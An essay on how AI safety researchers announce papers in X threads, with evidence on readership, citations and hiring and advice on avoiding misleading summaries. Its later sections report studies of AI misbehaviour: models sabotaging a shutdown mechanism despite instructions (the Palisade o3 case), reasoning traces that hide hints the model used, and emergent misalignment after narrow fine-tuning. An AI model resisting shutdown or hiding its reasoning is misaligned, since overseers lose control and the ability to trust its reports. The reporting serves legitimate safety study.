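# Promoting AI safety papers with threads on X

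## What a paper thread is and why safety researchers write them

A paper thread is a series of short, linked posts, usually on X (formerly Twitter), in which an author announces a new research paper. AI safety researchers commonly write one when they have a new paper, and so do the companies and non-profits that employ them. Most people who see a thread come across it in their feed and may give it only a few seconds, whereas people who read an abstract have already opened the paper.

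Paper threads began outside AI safety. *Tips for writing academic paper threads* (2022), from a plant science laboratory in England, called them the "latest genre in scientific writing". By then, AI researchers were relying heavily on Twitter. In *Observations from tracking Twitter*, Jason Wei wrote that he realised in early 2022 that a good researcher also has to persuade other people to engage with the work. He wrote that the social side of AI research largely revolved around Twitter, where people discussed papers, heard about jobs and met collaborators. Twitter has since been renamed X, and many academics have moved or copied their posts to Bluesky, a similar network.

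### How a paper reaches its readers

Most AI safety papers first appear as preprints, which are papers that authors make public before peer review. Authors upload them to arXiv, a free online archive, and anyone can usually read them within a few days. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not referee it. Authors who want a peer-reviewed version submit the paper to a machine learning conference, where reviewers typically take months to decide. Some safety papers never go through review. A paper can therefore get most of its attention before any independent referee has checked it.

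In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), the safety researcher Ethan Perez says that writing the preprint itself takes two to four weeks or more, and longer for a first paper, partly because researchers discover while drafting which experiments they still need to run.

Many authors publish a plainer account alongside the preprint, on a company's research blog or on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two connected sites where some AI safety researchers discuss their work. In AI safety, a forum post can also be the only publication. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, counts such posts as publications. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of scholars published their results in some form, which could be a paper, a forum post or a codebase.

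Researchers normally post the thread on the day the paper comes out. Other fields favour similar timing, and University of Michigan IHPI, a health policy institute, suggests it too. But health papers usually come out after peer review and AI papers before it, so readers of an AI thread have less basis for trusting the paper than readers of a medical one.

Perez's reading habits help explain why authors write threads. He thinks reading papers is generally less useful than running one's own experiments, except at the start of a project or when a paper bears directly on current work. To keep up with the field, he recommends Twitter and whatever colleagues share on Slack or collaborators send. When a paper is loosely related to his work, he reads the title, the abstract and the first figure, perhaps the introduction, and usually stops there. A good thread gives him roughly that material without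 his having to search for it. This is one researcher's routine, but authors have few other ways to reach readers like him.

Researchers also write threads because some papers don't get noticed without promotion. In *On Being Visible as a Researcher (Some Lessons)*, Yong (2024), a doctoral student in language AI, writes that he was advised early on to do good work and wait for recognition, but came to think of good work as "only the bare minimum". Researchers have more preprints than they can read, so they use shortcuts, such as asking who a student's supervisor is. These shortcuts favour papers from famous laboratories or with famous senior authors. Authors with neither advantage have to publicise their work themselves, and a thread requires only time.

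### The parts of a thread

The opening post states the main result, usually above the paper's most striking figure. The next posts explain what the researchers did and then give the findings, ideally one per post. The Sainsbury Laboratory's *Twitter threads*, a guide for plant scientists, recommends that each post make sense on its own. This is sensible on X because anyone can repost a single post from the middle of a thread to people who haven't seen the rest. A post on the study's limitations should come before the end, though the format doesn't require one. The last posts link to the paper and any blog version, and name the co-authors.

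Two threads from 2025 are examples of the form. In February, Owain Evans announced *Emergent Misalignment*, on which he was senior author, from his own account. His opening post gave the whole finding, so readers could learn it without reading further. The team had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the narrow task of writing insecure code without warning the user, and the model then behaved badly in general, expressing hostility to humans, giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. In the same post, Evans named the effect "emergent misalignment" and said the team could not fully explain it.

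In April 2025 Anthropic used its company account to announce a study of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In the opening post, Anthropic asked whether this working accurately showed how the model reached its answer, and said it did not. It added that this matters because developers hope to catch unsafe behaviour by reading the working. Later posts covered the method and results. The researchers had slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

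A senior author posted the first of these threads, and an organisation posted the second. First authors post many others, since they did most of the work and can answer technical questions in the replies. The choice affects who sees the thread, because a supervisor or a company often has far more followers than a student. Authors can reach more people through amplification, which means getting an account with a larger or more relevant audience to repost the thread or quote it (repost it with a comment). Some accounts mainly share other people's papers, and Perez names two of them, Aran Komatsuzaki and AK, as good sources of interesting work on language models. One of these accounts may announce a paper before its author does.

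New posts go at the end of a thread. When an author finds a mistake, University of Michigan IHPI suggests correcting it in a reply to the last post, and advises against deleting a post or inserting one in the middle. An author can also quote an old thread to start a new one, for example when a conference accepts the preprint or a follow-up study appears.

### Neel Nanda's advice

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has given some of the most specific advice on threads in AI safety. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying its internals. Nanda has supervised about fifty junior researchers, many through MATS, and his advice on threads follows from his advice on papers.

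*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) starts from the premise that research matters only if people read it, understand it and build on it. Nanda argues that readers will rarely take away more than a few sentences, so the author has to choose those sentences and use the rest of the paper to support them. He recommends one to three specific, novel claims that share a theme. If the author doesn't decide what to leave out, readers may forget the part that mattered.

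His paper on refusal, for example, can be reduced to the central claim that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Other researchers had already shown that models represent many concepts this way, and it was well known that retraining could break a model's refusals. The new part was finding the direction for refusal and using interpretability tools to remove it with little compute. An author who cannot explain what is new in a sentence or two will struggle to write an opening post, and Nanda would say the paper is not ready either.

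He applies the same thinking to how to divide time on a paper. Because far more people read the abstract than the appendix, he suggests, "only half joking", spending about the same amount of time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined.

Nanda wants a paper's main figure to be an explanatory diagram that would also catch the eye as the first image of a thread. One he likes, from *Emergent Misalignment*, shows the insecure code used in training beside the model's malicious answers to unrelated questions. Another comes from his own work on "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get unseen examples right. Nanda and his co-authors took apart a tiny network that had learned to add numbers the way a clock does, wrapping round at a fixed total. They worked out the algorithm and found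 that it had formed gradually, starting well before the sudden improvement. Few readers at the time knew what it meant to reverse-engineer a network, so the team used a diagram of the algorithm as the paper's first figure and the thread's lead image.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Nanda turned to the thread itself. His starting point was that "95% of people do not read beyond tweet 1". The first post must therefore contain the whole story, and within the old limit of 280 characters. X also allows much longer posts, but the feed shows only the beginning of them, and Nanda expects people not to click for the rest. His other rules for the first post are these:

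- Include one eye-catching figure that a reader can understand with little context. It should usually be the first figure in the paper too.
- Give a sentence on the problem the paper addresses, since readers may not even know that the author does machine learning research.
- Use keywords that people will recognise, and avoid jargon if the thread is for readers outside the specialism.
- Never put the link to the paper in the first post.
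- Never use a screenshot of the title, author list and abstract as the image, because it is boring and nobody will read it.

The 95% is a rule of thumb, and Nanda offered no measurement to support it. But even if only half of readers stopped at the first post, that post would still deserve more work than any other. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that this was a lot to fit into 280 characters, especially if the author also had to establish expertise. Nanda answered that the author can skip establishing expertise and just say that there is a paper.

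Nanda distinguishes this from hype. He wants more people to understand the work correctly, and he thinks it is bad if they come away with too favourable an impression of it. He concedes that hype can be useful to an author, but he thinks people overlook that experienced researchers can usually tell when a paper has no substance, and that they think less of its authors. These researchers are often the ones who later hire or choose doctoral students.

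### Credentials and hiring

That remark is the closest Nanda comes to linking threads with jobs. His main claim about hiring is about the research itself. He told 80,000 Hours that a paper is a "portable credential" because, if the work is good and people have time to see that, it matters little whether the author wrote it during a prestigious PhD or alone. He has also told newcomers to interpretability that public research output is their best credential. Hiring is uncertain and applicants all want to look like the perfect fit, so hiring managers look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a record of finished projects. Nanda thinks that if the record is strong enough, interviewers may do little more than check for warning signs and confirm that the applicant can write code.

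A popular thread is much weaker evidence of this kind, since its reach depends partly on who reposted it. It may help a job-seeker indirectly, if someone at the right lab sees the paper. Nanda thinks it helps a great deal when people inside a lab know and like an applicant's work. He suggests making personal contact by writing to researchers whose work the applicant admires, meeting them at conferences, and contacting someone on the team when applying for an advertised job.

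He tells newcomers that he tweets about all of his interpretability work, but he calls Twitter a "confusing, chaotic place" that is only okay for keeping up with the field. He also tells them not to worry much about keeping up, because most new papers, including hyped ones, will be irrelevant to them.

### Where other advisers differ

*How to Do a PhD in AI Safety*, by a doctoral student in the field, gives nearly the same rules for a thread as Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice*: an image in the first post, the point of the paper within the character limit, and the link at the end. The student pays more attention to distribution, advising authors to promote a single thread together and to ask senior collaborators, supervisors and colleagues to repost it. Co-authors who want to give their own version are advised to quote the main thread, so that their followers end up there.

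The student also sets a higher target of both a thread and a blog post that takes five to ten minutes to read, ideally for every paper and at least for every first-author paper. Such a post helps a busy reader decide whether to open the paper. Nanda likes companion posts too, but his kind is more useful to someone who has already read the paper. He would fill them with what a formal paper tends to leave out, such as hunches the authors can't fully defend, mistakes that took months to notice, and tips for anyone repeating the work.

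The student also makes a bolder claim, that a viral tweet or popular blog post can decide whether a paper collects citations in the hundreds or is soon forgotten. This is an opinion based on experience, and the relevant experiments come mostly from other fields.

Perez gives communication much less weight. In his rough scoring of what makes a strong collaborator, getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70% and communicating clearly, by which he means Slack messages, plots and presentations to the team, counts for 5%. He is scoring people in the middle of a project and Nanda is talking about the end of one, so both can be right. But a junior researcher who applied Nanda's equal shares of time to the whole job would be misreading him, and would probably spend too little time getting ideas to work to meet Perez's standard.

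Yong agrees that visibility matters but doubts that posting is the best way to get it. He thinks researchers can build a following most easily by leading a collaboration on a problem they care about and making it simple for others to join. Collaborators will cite the work because their names are on it, and will follow what comes next. By the end of 2024 he had grown more doubtful about posting. Many of the researchers he looked up to made little effort to be visible, and some had told him to tweet less. People also did not seem to connect a single viral post with its author. He now thought that publishing good research, working close to the state of the art and going to the main conferences was enough for the kind of job he wanted.

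## What threads do for readership, citations and hiring

The claims so far about what a thread achieves have been opinions, but researchers in other fields, mainly biology, medicine and economics, have run experiments. None of the experiments used AI safety papers, and nearly all took place before Twitter became X. They suggest that a post can bring a paper extra readers for a day or two, and that any gain in citations is usually small. Having a respected researcher share the paper can help in a job search.

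### Readership

Eleven life scientists who were already popular on Twitter ran the experiment closest to what an individual author does. Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, each chose a journal in their own field. About once a month, their coordinator picked five of its newest articles at random. The scientist tweeted about one and left the other four as controls. Ten rounds per journal gave them 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. They wrote the posts as they normally would, with a summary, a picture and a link, and did not tell their followers about the experiment. Because the article to tweet about was chosen at random, they could attribute a large difference between the groups to tweeting rather than to the quality of the articles.

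In the five journals with daily download figures, readers downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. After that, the difference was smaller and varied a lot between journals.

The absolute numbers are less impressive than the multiples. In a month, the average tweet got about 3,000 views and 18 clicks on the link, or roughly six clicks per thousand views. Most people who see a thread will therefore learn only what is in the posts, which supports Nanda's advice about the first post.

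Follower counts did not predict clicks well. The scientist with the most followers, about 39,000 at the start, averaged two clicks per tweet, while one with just under 10,000 averaged 54. They tweeted about different journals, which may explain some of the difference, but the biggest account won't necessarily send the most readers.

A neurosurgery journal got no measurable benefit from tweeting its articles. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024) posted 89 articles once each from the journal's official account and left 88 others unpromoted. A year later, the promoted articles averaged 183 downloads and the others 188. The account had fewer than 3,500 followers even three years after the trial. Vieli and colleagues counted downloads over a whole year, and the totals varied so much between articles that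 a couple of dozen extra readers in the first week would be hard to detect. The two experiments are compatible if a tweet causes a short burst of reading and little afterwards.

### Citations

Three years after their tweets, Branch and colleagues counted citations. On Google Scholar, the tweeted articles averaged 13.4 and the controls 12.0, a gain of 12%. On Web of Science, which counts fewer sources, the gain was 7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out gains of that size. By their own estimate, they would have needed about 330 tweeted articles to detect a true gain of 12%, and 770 to detect one of 7%. Their results make a doubling of citations very unlikely but leave a modest gain possible. They also point out that popular science accounts tend to have as many followers from the general public, who don't write papers, as from among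 scientists.

Two medical trials reported clear gains, and both have drawn serious criticism. In the first, a network of chest surgeons tweeted 56 of 112 articles to a combined following of about 53,000. They reported that after a year the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations and the others 0.7. In *Intention to Tweet*, the publishing consultant Davis (2020) objected that he could find tweets for only 23 of the 56 articles and that the surgeons had not named the source of their citation counts. He then rebuilt the dataset and reported in The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020) that after about 2.4 years the tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9. That difference is well within chance, but the surgeons stand by their data.

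The second trial covered 694 cardiology articles. The reported gain was 43% in the first announcement and 12% in the full results. Davis calculated on The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, that a trial of this size had about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of one citation per article. Small trials that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, which could explain the fall. Davis later obtained the data, and *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance* (Davis, 2022) shows that the 12% was significant only under a statistical model that assumes citation counts vary much less than they do. A more suitable model gave a similar estimate, 13%, but with a plausible range from a loss of 5% to a gain of 33%. The promoted articles were also free to read for 24 hours, so any gain may not be due entirely to the tweets.

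Other trials are no more encouraging. The neurosurgery articles that Vieli and colleagues promoted had slightly fewer citations after two years than the ones they didn't promote, though this difference could also be due to chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a trial of 162 articles in which the median article had one citation after about a year in both groups. A headache journal promoted 24 papers, and their citations rose by 11% to 19% depending on the database, a significant difference in two of the three databases it checked. But the journal used press releases, custom graphics, blogs and several social networks, which is far more promotion than a thread.

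My reading of these trials would be a gain of about a tenth, or none.

 For an author who expects ten citations, that means one more at best.

Machine learning is the one field where the figures look much larger. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied more than 8,000 papers shared by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, the two paper-sharing accounts that Perez recommends. They paired each paper with one that the account had not shared, from the same year and publication venue, whose authors had similar citation records. They also matched the papers by topic, using a language model to compare titles and abstracts. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

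However, these accounts choose what to share, presumably papers that look exciting. Other researchers may cite an exciting paper whether or not AK posts it. Matching can only remove measured differences, and nobody has a good measure of how novel or surprising a paper is.

Weissburg and colleagues tried to account for this. They compared the conference review scores of the two papers in each pair and found no significant difference, though scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. Before they adjusted for these scores, sharing seemed to raise a paper's chance of being in the more-cited half by 19 percentage points. The adjusted effects were smaller but still positive. This correction works only if the qualities that attract influencers and citations raise review scores to a similar degree. Reviewers also look for careful experiments and clear writing, and can give a solid, dull paper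 the same score as a surprising one. *Emergent Misalignment*, for example, would probably have attracted plenty of citations without help from a large account.

There is good evidence that people on Twitter pick out stronger papers. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019. Articles that people tweeted about tended to be more highly cited than others from the same field and year, even after the researchers excluded authors' tweets about their own work. The pattern also held for tweets about articles from earlier years, which may have received many of their citations before the tweet.

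The true effect in machine learning is therefore probably well below a doubling. It could still be larger than in biology, because AI researchers rely heavily on X. Half of the papers in the matched study reached AK's or Komatsuzaki's followers within a day of appearing on arXiv. But even a large effect would come from one of these accounts sharing the paper, and most threads don't lead to that.

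Code may be a better sign of a paper's prospects than social media attention. *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used activity on GitHub, the site where most AI researchers publish their code, to predict which AI papers would be among the most cited a year later. In the first weeks, GitHub activity was at least as informative as the authors' track records and more informative than the Twitter data in the comparison. This correlation may not be causal either, since good papers attract programmers too. Still, an author with a spare day might do more for the paper by making its code easy to run than by rewriting the thread again.

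### Hiring

The best evidence on hiring comes from economics, where new PhDs apply for jobs in the same few months each year, mostly on the strength of one paper. Employers interview candidates around December and January, invite some to visit, and then make offers. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 519 candidates during the 2022–23 season.

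Each candidate wrote a tweet about their paper, and the researchers posted the tweets from an account they had set up for the purpose. They chose some candidates at random and asked established economists who worked on similar topics to quote post those candidates' tweets. The 80 economists who took part had a median of about 13,000 followers and made 88% of the quote posts assigned to them.

The control group's tweets also went out, so the experiment measured the effect of amplification by a senior researcher. It did not test whether candidates who post without that amplification do better than those who don't post.

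| Outcome | Average in the control group | Change for candidates assigned a quote post |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the tweet | 899 | +3,970 (441%) |
| Likes | 3.9 | +11.8 (303%) |
| Interviews | 16.6 | +1.2, not significant |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | +1.1 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | +0.4, borderline |
| Job offers, women only | 3.0 | +0.9 |

One more campus visit is a large effect for a single post. It is about what candidates gained from having a published paper, or one that a journal had asked them to revise, and about half the advantage of a PhD from a top-30 university. But the plausible range is wide, from almost no extra visits to two. A fifth of the candidates also didn't answer the follow-up survey, and when Qiu and colleagues accounted for the bias this may have caused, they could no longer rule out zero effect on visits.

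The quote posts seem to have given candidates more options without making them more likely to find work. By May 2023, 92% of the respondents in each group had a job, and the researchers found no significant difference in salary or satisfaction. They also found no clear effect on interviews, possibly because many employers had already sent invitations when the quote posts began.

Who shared a paper seemed to matter more than how many followers they had. Candidates whose promoters had above-median citation counts got 2.1 more campus visits than those with less-cited promoters. Candidates whose promoters had fewer followers did better than those with more popular ones, perhaps because the less popular economists tweeted less often and their followers paid more attention to each post. Enthusiastic wording made little difference. In a commentary on the study, *Improving the job market in economics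 (and beyond…)*, Rousseau (2026) suggests that employers learn from a quote post that a candidate's work is close to that of an economist they already know. The researchers matched promoters to candidates by topic, not at random, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. They still suggest that job-seekers should ask a respected researcher in their area for a repost before approaching large general accounts.

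It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI safety. Economics departments sort through hundreds of applications in a few weeks, so a small reminder at the right moment may change whom they invite. AI safety organisations don't share a hiring season, and Nanda says hiring managers give most weight to finished projects. He and Wei report anecdotes about visibility and jobs in AI, which make an indirect benefit plausible but don't show how large it is.

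### Who benefits most

The gain for women in the economics experiment is striking because women appear to promote their own work less. Earlier research cited by Qiu and colleagues found that women were 28% less likely than men to share their own papers on Twitter. Chen, one of the authors, told Hindi (2026), in *Can a tweet become a job offer?*, that they wanted to test whether promotion by other people could help make opportunities more equal. The figure of 0.9 offers comes from a subgroup of fewer than a third of the candidates, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

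The researchers found no comparable benefit for under-represented groups as a whole. Rousseau speculates that departments trying to hire more women noticed candidates they would otherwise have missed, and that other groups may already have had informal support. *Using social media to promote academic research*, a study of other disciplines, found no sign that Twitter users shared women's papers less, or that tweets about those papers were less strongly linked to citations. If that is also true in AI safety, the problem may lie more in who posts than in how readers respond.

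Candidates from top-30 universities gained more from a quote post than other candidates did, with 4.3 more interviews and 2.1 more campus visits. Nobody has tested what would happen if every candidate received the same promotion, but Rousseau thinks other candidates could then gain more, because the most sought-after candidates can accept only one job each and employers would know more about the rest.

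Social media favours famous institutions less than the press does. Yang and colleagues found that the top 50 universities produced 21% of papers but received 43% of mainstream media coverage and 31% of Twitter coverage. For a junior author at a little-known university, a thread is a more realistic route to attention than a newspaper, although the author is still at a disadvantage.

### Followers

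A thread might also bring the author followers who will see the next paper. Wei went from 378 followers to 23,600 between February 2022 and May 2023. Over that period, he logged 83 tweets that he had put some thought into and how many followers he gained in the 24 hours after each.

His follower gains were very uneven. He gained 12,500 followers in those 24-hour windows, 8,100 of them from his ten best tweets. In the top two, he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that he had become a research scientist at Google. Together they brought in about 4,700 followers, more than the 73 tweets outside the top ten combined. Neither was about a paper, and few authors have news like that to share.

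He was also bad at predicting how many likes and followers a tweet would get. The guesses he made before posting were only slightly better than nothing. Likes were also a poor measure of lasting interest. A joke about Mountain View got 904 likes and 64 new followers, while his New Year's resolution got 631 likes and 412 new followers.

When he had four times as many followers, he got fewer than four times as many likes. But the share of new followers who arrived on days when he hadn't recently posted rose from 41% early on to 61% later. Some of that rise may reflect his growing reputation as a researcher, and the log doesn't have enough information to separate that from the effect of his tweeting.

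Wei stopped keeping the log because he noticed that he was spending his free moments thinking up jokes and clever tweets that would get likes. He did not believe that the most thoughtful posts got the most likes. He decided to look at the numbers less and post things he considered insightful.

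## Writing a thread that does not mislead

An author who has to fit a finding into 280 characters tends to cut the conditions first: which model was tested, what the test was, and how often the result occurred. Readers then often assume the finding is more general than it is. The steps below, listed in the order an author would take them, matter most for surprising results, which people are likely to repeat without opening the paper.

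### Before posting

Authors should first check the rules of any conference that is reviewing the paper. Most machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and a popular thread can give the names away. All five of these organisers let authors post a preprint during review, but their rules on publicity differ:

- ICML in 2026 also allowed talks, but forbade authors to advertise work, on social media or elsewhere, as being under submission to ICML.
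- NeurIPS (2026) told authors not to label a public version as under review there. It also warned that it might treat "aggressive advertising" of a submitted paper as a violation, without defining "aggressive".
- CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned authors in 2026 from discussing a submitted paper with the media before acceptance, and threatened to remove the paper if they did. Authors could still describe the work itself if they didn't mention the submission.
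- ICLR allows arXiv preprints in its author guidelines for 2027, which have no separate rule on social media. Its decisions are due on 9 December 2026.
- ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, lets authors post and discuss preprints at any time. It warns that sharing a paper widely makes it harder to recruit reviewers.

A single thread that describes the finding without naming the conference would probably satisfy all five. Anyone planning more, such as press interviews, should ask the programme chairs first. An author who doesn't ask risks a rejection unrelated to the paper's quality.

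Last year's rules may not apply. For its 2022 conference, CVPR's *Reviewer Guidelines* listed a "Social Media Silence Period" of more than four months, starting four weeks before the submission deadline. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, announced a new call for papers on the conference blog. ICML lists a paper deadline of 22 January and final decisions on 3 May, so authors who want to post a thread between those dates should read the new call.

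Some evidence suggests that anonymity affects review scores. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) analysed about 1,900 reviews of accepted language-processing papers. For papers from the 50 institutions that published most, reviewers who knew who the authors were gave an average score of 3.47 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 3.21. There was no significant difference for other institutions. These results don't measure the effect of a thread, because reviewers can recognise authors without seeing one and the data exclude rejected papers. But they give an unknown author little reason to hope that publicity during review will raise a paper's scores.

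Authors can also wait until a paper is accepted before promoting it. Of the 75 researchers Pranav and colleagues surveyed, 56% promoted their papers only after acceptance, and 17% promoted them before submission. Early promotion was more common in a group of fields that included safety and alignment (22%) than in a group that included translation and work on less-resourced languages (7%).

The next step is to publish the paper, with a working link, before posting the thread. Otherwise people will spend the busiest day of the discussion arguing about a summary that nobody outside the team can check.

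### Writing the posts

Nanda allows a paper one to three claims, but an opening post has room for only one. The post should state which models were tested, under what conditions, and how often the result occurred out of how many attempts. "Models deceive their users" and "one of six models deceived a simulated user in 4 of 100 runs" could describe the same experiment, but a reader who sees only the first will probably overestimate how often the deception occurred.

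Even careful organisations leave the rate for a later post. Anthropic's opening post on reasoning models, for example, gave no percentages, so someone who read only that post could have concluded that the models never mentioned the hints they used.

An author can also add too many qualifications. A post with six is hard to understand, and readers may scroll past a result that deserves their attention. The qualifications worth keeping are those that would change what a reader believes or does. For example, a thread needs to include whether the researchers had told the model to behave badly, but it can usually leave the exact number of test questions to the paper.

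After the opening, each post should present one piece of evidence and the condition that produced it. If the condition is in the previous post, people who see the number reposted alone won't know what it means. A comparison counts as one piece of evidence, because readers can easily attach a number to the wrong condition when the two numbers are in separate posts.

The main limitation belongs in the second or third post, while people are still reading. It should be the specific fact a well-informed critic would raise, such as a prompt that pushed the model towards the result, rather than a general remark that more research is needed. If the thread leaves it out, a critic will probably post it, and many people who saw the original claim will never see the criticism.

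Then the author should name the co-authors and the earlier work the paper builds on. If the thread leaves out earlier work, it claims more novelty than the paper does, and the people most likely to notice are the researchers whose work is missing. Many researchers already feel overlooked; 40% of those surveyed by Pranav and colleagues said that other people's preprints overshadowed their own work.

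The last post should link to the paper, so that experts can check the thread's claims, and say whether the paper has been peer reviewed. The chairs of ICLR argue that one job of peer review is to signal credibility to people who can't judge the research themselves but have to make policy, business or personal decisions based on it. A preprint doesn't have that signal, and readers outside the field may not know this unless the author says so.

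### After posting

Authors should post when they have time to answer questions over the next day or two, because a post brings in most of its extra readers in that period. If they don't answer, other people will guess at the answers. Good questions can also improve the research by suggesting an explanation that the authors haven't tested.

An author who finds an error in a thread should correct it in a reply at the end. Few people who saw the opening post will scroll that far, so the author should also quote post the opening with the correction and ask anyone who shared the thread to share the correction too. Deleting the post without explanation leaves screenshots and news stories uncorrected. If the error is in the paper, the author should also update the preprint. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors who discover a significant error before final publication to tell the programme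 chairs promptly, and to correct or retract the paper.

### The Palisade Research thread

Palisade Research is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and briefs policymakers on the results. On 24 May 2025 it posted a thread about o3, then OpenAI's most capable model. Palisade had given o3 some maths problems and told it partway through that its computer would shut down. In the opening post, Palisade reported that o3 had sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to avoid being turned off, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This was true, but Palisade did not say in that post how often it happened.

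The rates appeared later in the thread. With an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, compared with 79 of 100 without the instruction.

Readers could easily mix these up. The opening post was about disobeying an explicit instruction, and 79 is the more memorable number. Anyone who combined the two would conclude that o3 disobeyed the instruction 79% of the time, about eleven times the real rate. Some later reports did attach a figure to the wrong condition or model. Other retellings left out the details. Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade in a House hearing and told colleagues that the AI had "chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of its programmers. "On occasion" fairly describes 7%, but nobody listening could have known which model this was or what it had been told.

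An opening post with the rate and the condition would have fitted within the old limit:

> We gave OpenAI's o3 some maths problems, then warned it partway through that its computer would shut down. In 7 of 100 test runs it sabotaged the shutdown, despite an instruction to allow it. Without that instruction, it did so in 79 of 100. We don't yet know why.

This version is less dramatic, but 7 in 100 is still a troubling failure rate for a direct instruction about shutdown. Each number is next to its condition, so a journalist who copies the post will copy both. The last sentence discourages readers from assuming that o3 wanted to survive.

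The second post could add that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they were given the instruction. The third could give the main limitation, which is that the model had also been told to finish the maths problems and couldn't do so if it shut down. After that, Palisade could credit the researchers who predicted this behaviour decades earlier, and link to the transcripts.

Palisade published a full write-up on 5 July, six weeks after the thread. By then, commenters had objected that the two instructions conflicted, and Palisade had tested clearer ones. These reduced the resistance but didn't always end it, and OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, but warned that the models had probably recognised this scenario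 as fictional. It wrote that it could not be certain why the models resisted, and that the models of the time posed no significant threat.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already started checking the result. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which Nanda co-wrote, describes their similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They began before Palisade had shared its code, so they had to reconstruct the test from published transcripts. Posting a thread before the full account is ready can make this extra work necessary.

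When the DeepMind researchers told Gemini in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they made clear that this instruction took priority over every other, it complied in every run, and it still did when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The researchers concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous and that the test offered little evidence of a survival drive. They still saw a legitimate concern, because an AI agent that misreads ambiguous instructions can cause unintended harm.

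The remaining 16% of runs is not comparable with Palisade's 7%, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around first, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. An author who put the two figures side by side in a thread would make the same kind of mistake as the people who misquoted the 79%.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation and that the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task. This reasoning is what worries safety researchers, the reader said, and developers can't write an exception for every case where it leads to harm. One of the DeepMind authors replied that following instructions and trying to finish the task were enough to explain the results, so the case was no longer evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.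 Palisade agreed that the models seemed to be driven largely by completing the task, and pointed out that it had never claimed they had a survival drive.

So the two teams disagreed less than many of their readers realised. Palisade's finding held up, and DeepMind undermined only an interpretation that the opening post had encouraged.

It would also have helped readers judge the result to know that Palisade found the behaviour on roughly the second thing it tried. Researchers who try hundreds of prompts can eventually get a model to do almost anything, so a result that appears almost at once is stronger evidence. Threads on similar studies should include how long the researchers searched.

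The peer-reviewed version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), is much more specific, and its title includes both the condition and the limited scope. It reports that, in more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time (confidence interval 96% to 98%), even when explicitly told not to. An author could base an opening post on that title, but should be careful with "up to 97%", because it is the highest rate found and many people would read it in a feed as typical.

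Palisade Research has a reasonable case for seeking publicity. In a fundraising appeal in late 2025, it argued that a better-informed public can push companies and governments to act more responsibly, and that the shutdown result had given policymakers a concrete example of the problem of controlling AI. Nature discussed the work, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, referred to it in the New York Times. Palisade was also considering briefing journalists on technical details, which might prevent some misquotations. In the same appeal, it conceded that experiments like this mostly show that a model can behave in a certain way, and reveal "less than we'd like" about when and why it does so.

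A more cautious thread might have reached fewer people. But politicians and journalists are the readers least likely to see a write-up six weeks later, so an organisation that wants to reach them has more reason to put the rate in the first post.

### Hype and bad summaries

Authors can mislead people without writing anything false. Surprising claims attract attention, and stating the conditions under which a claim holds usually makes it less surprising. An author who writes three accurate drafts and posts the most exciting one will therefore tend to pick the draft with the fewest conditions. Readers then reward that choice with likes, and Wei's experience shows how quickly someone can start writing to get likes.

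In AI safety, there can be incentives to exaggerate in either direction. An alarming result can bring press coverage and donations, while a reassuring one can help a company that sells the model. Palisade depends on donors and Google DeepMind was testing its own model, so readers had reason to look closely at both. Exaggeration hurts more than the author's reputation, because if one warning turns out to be overstated, people will find it easier to dismiss the next one.

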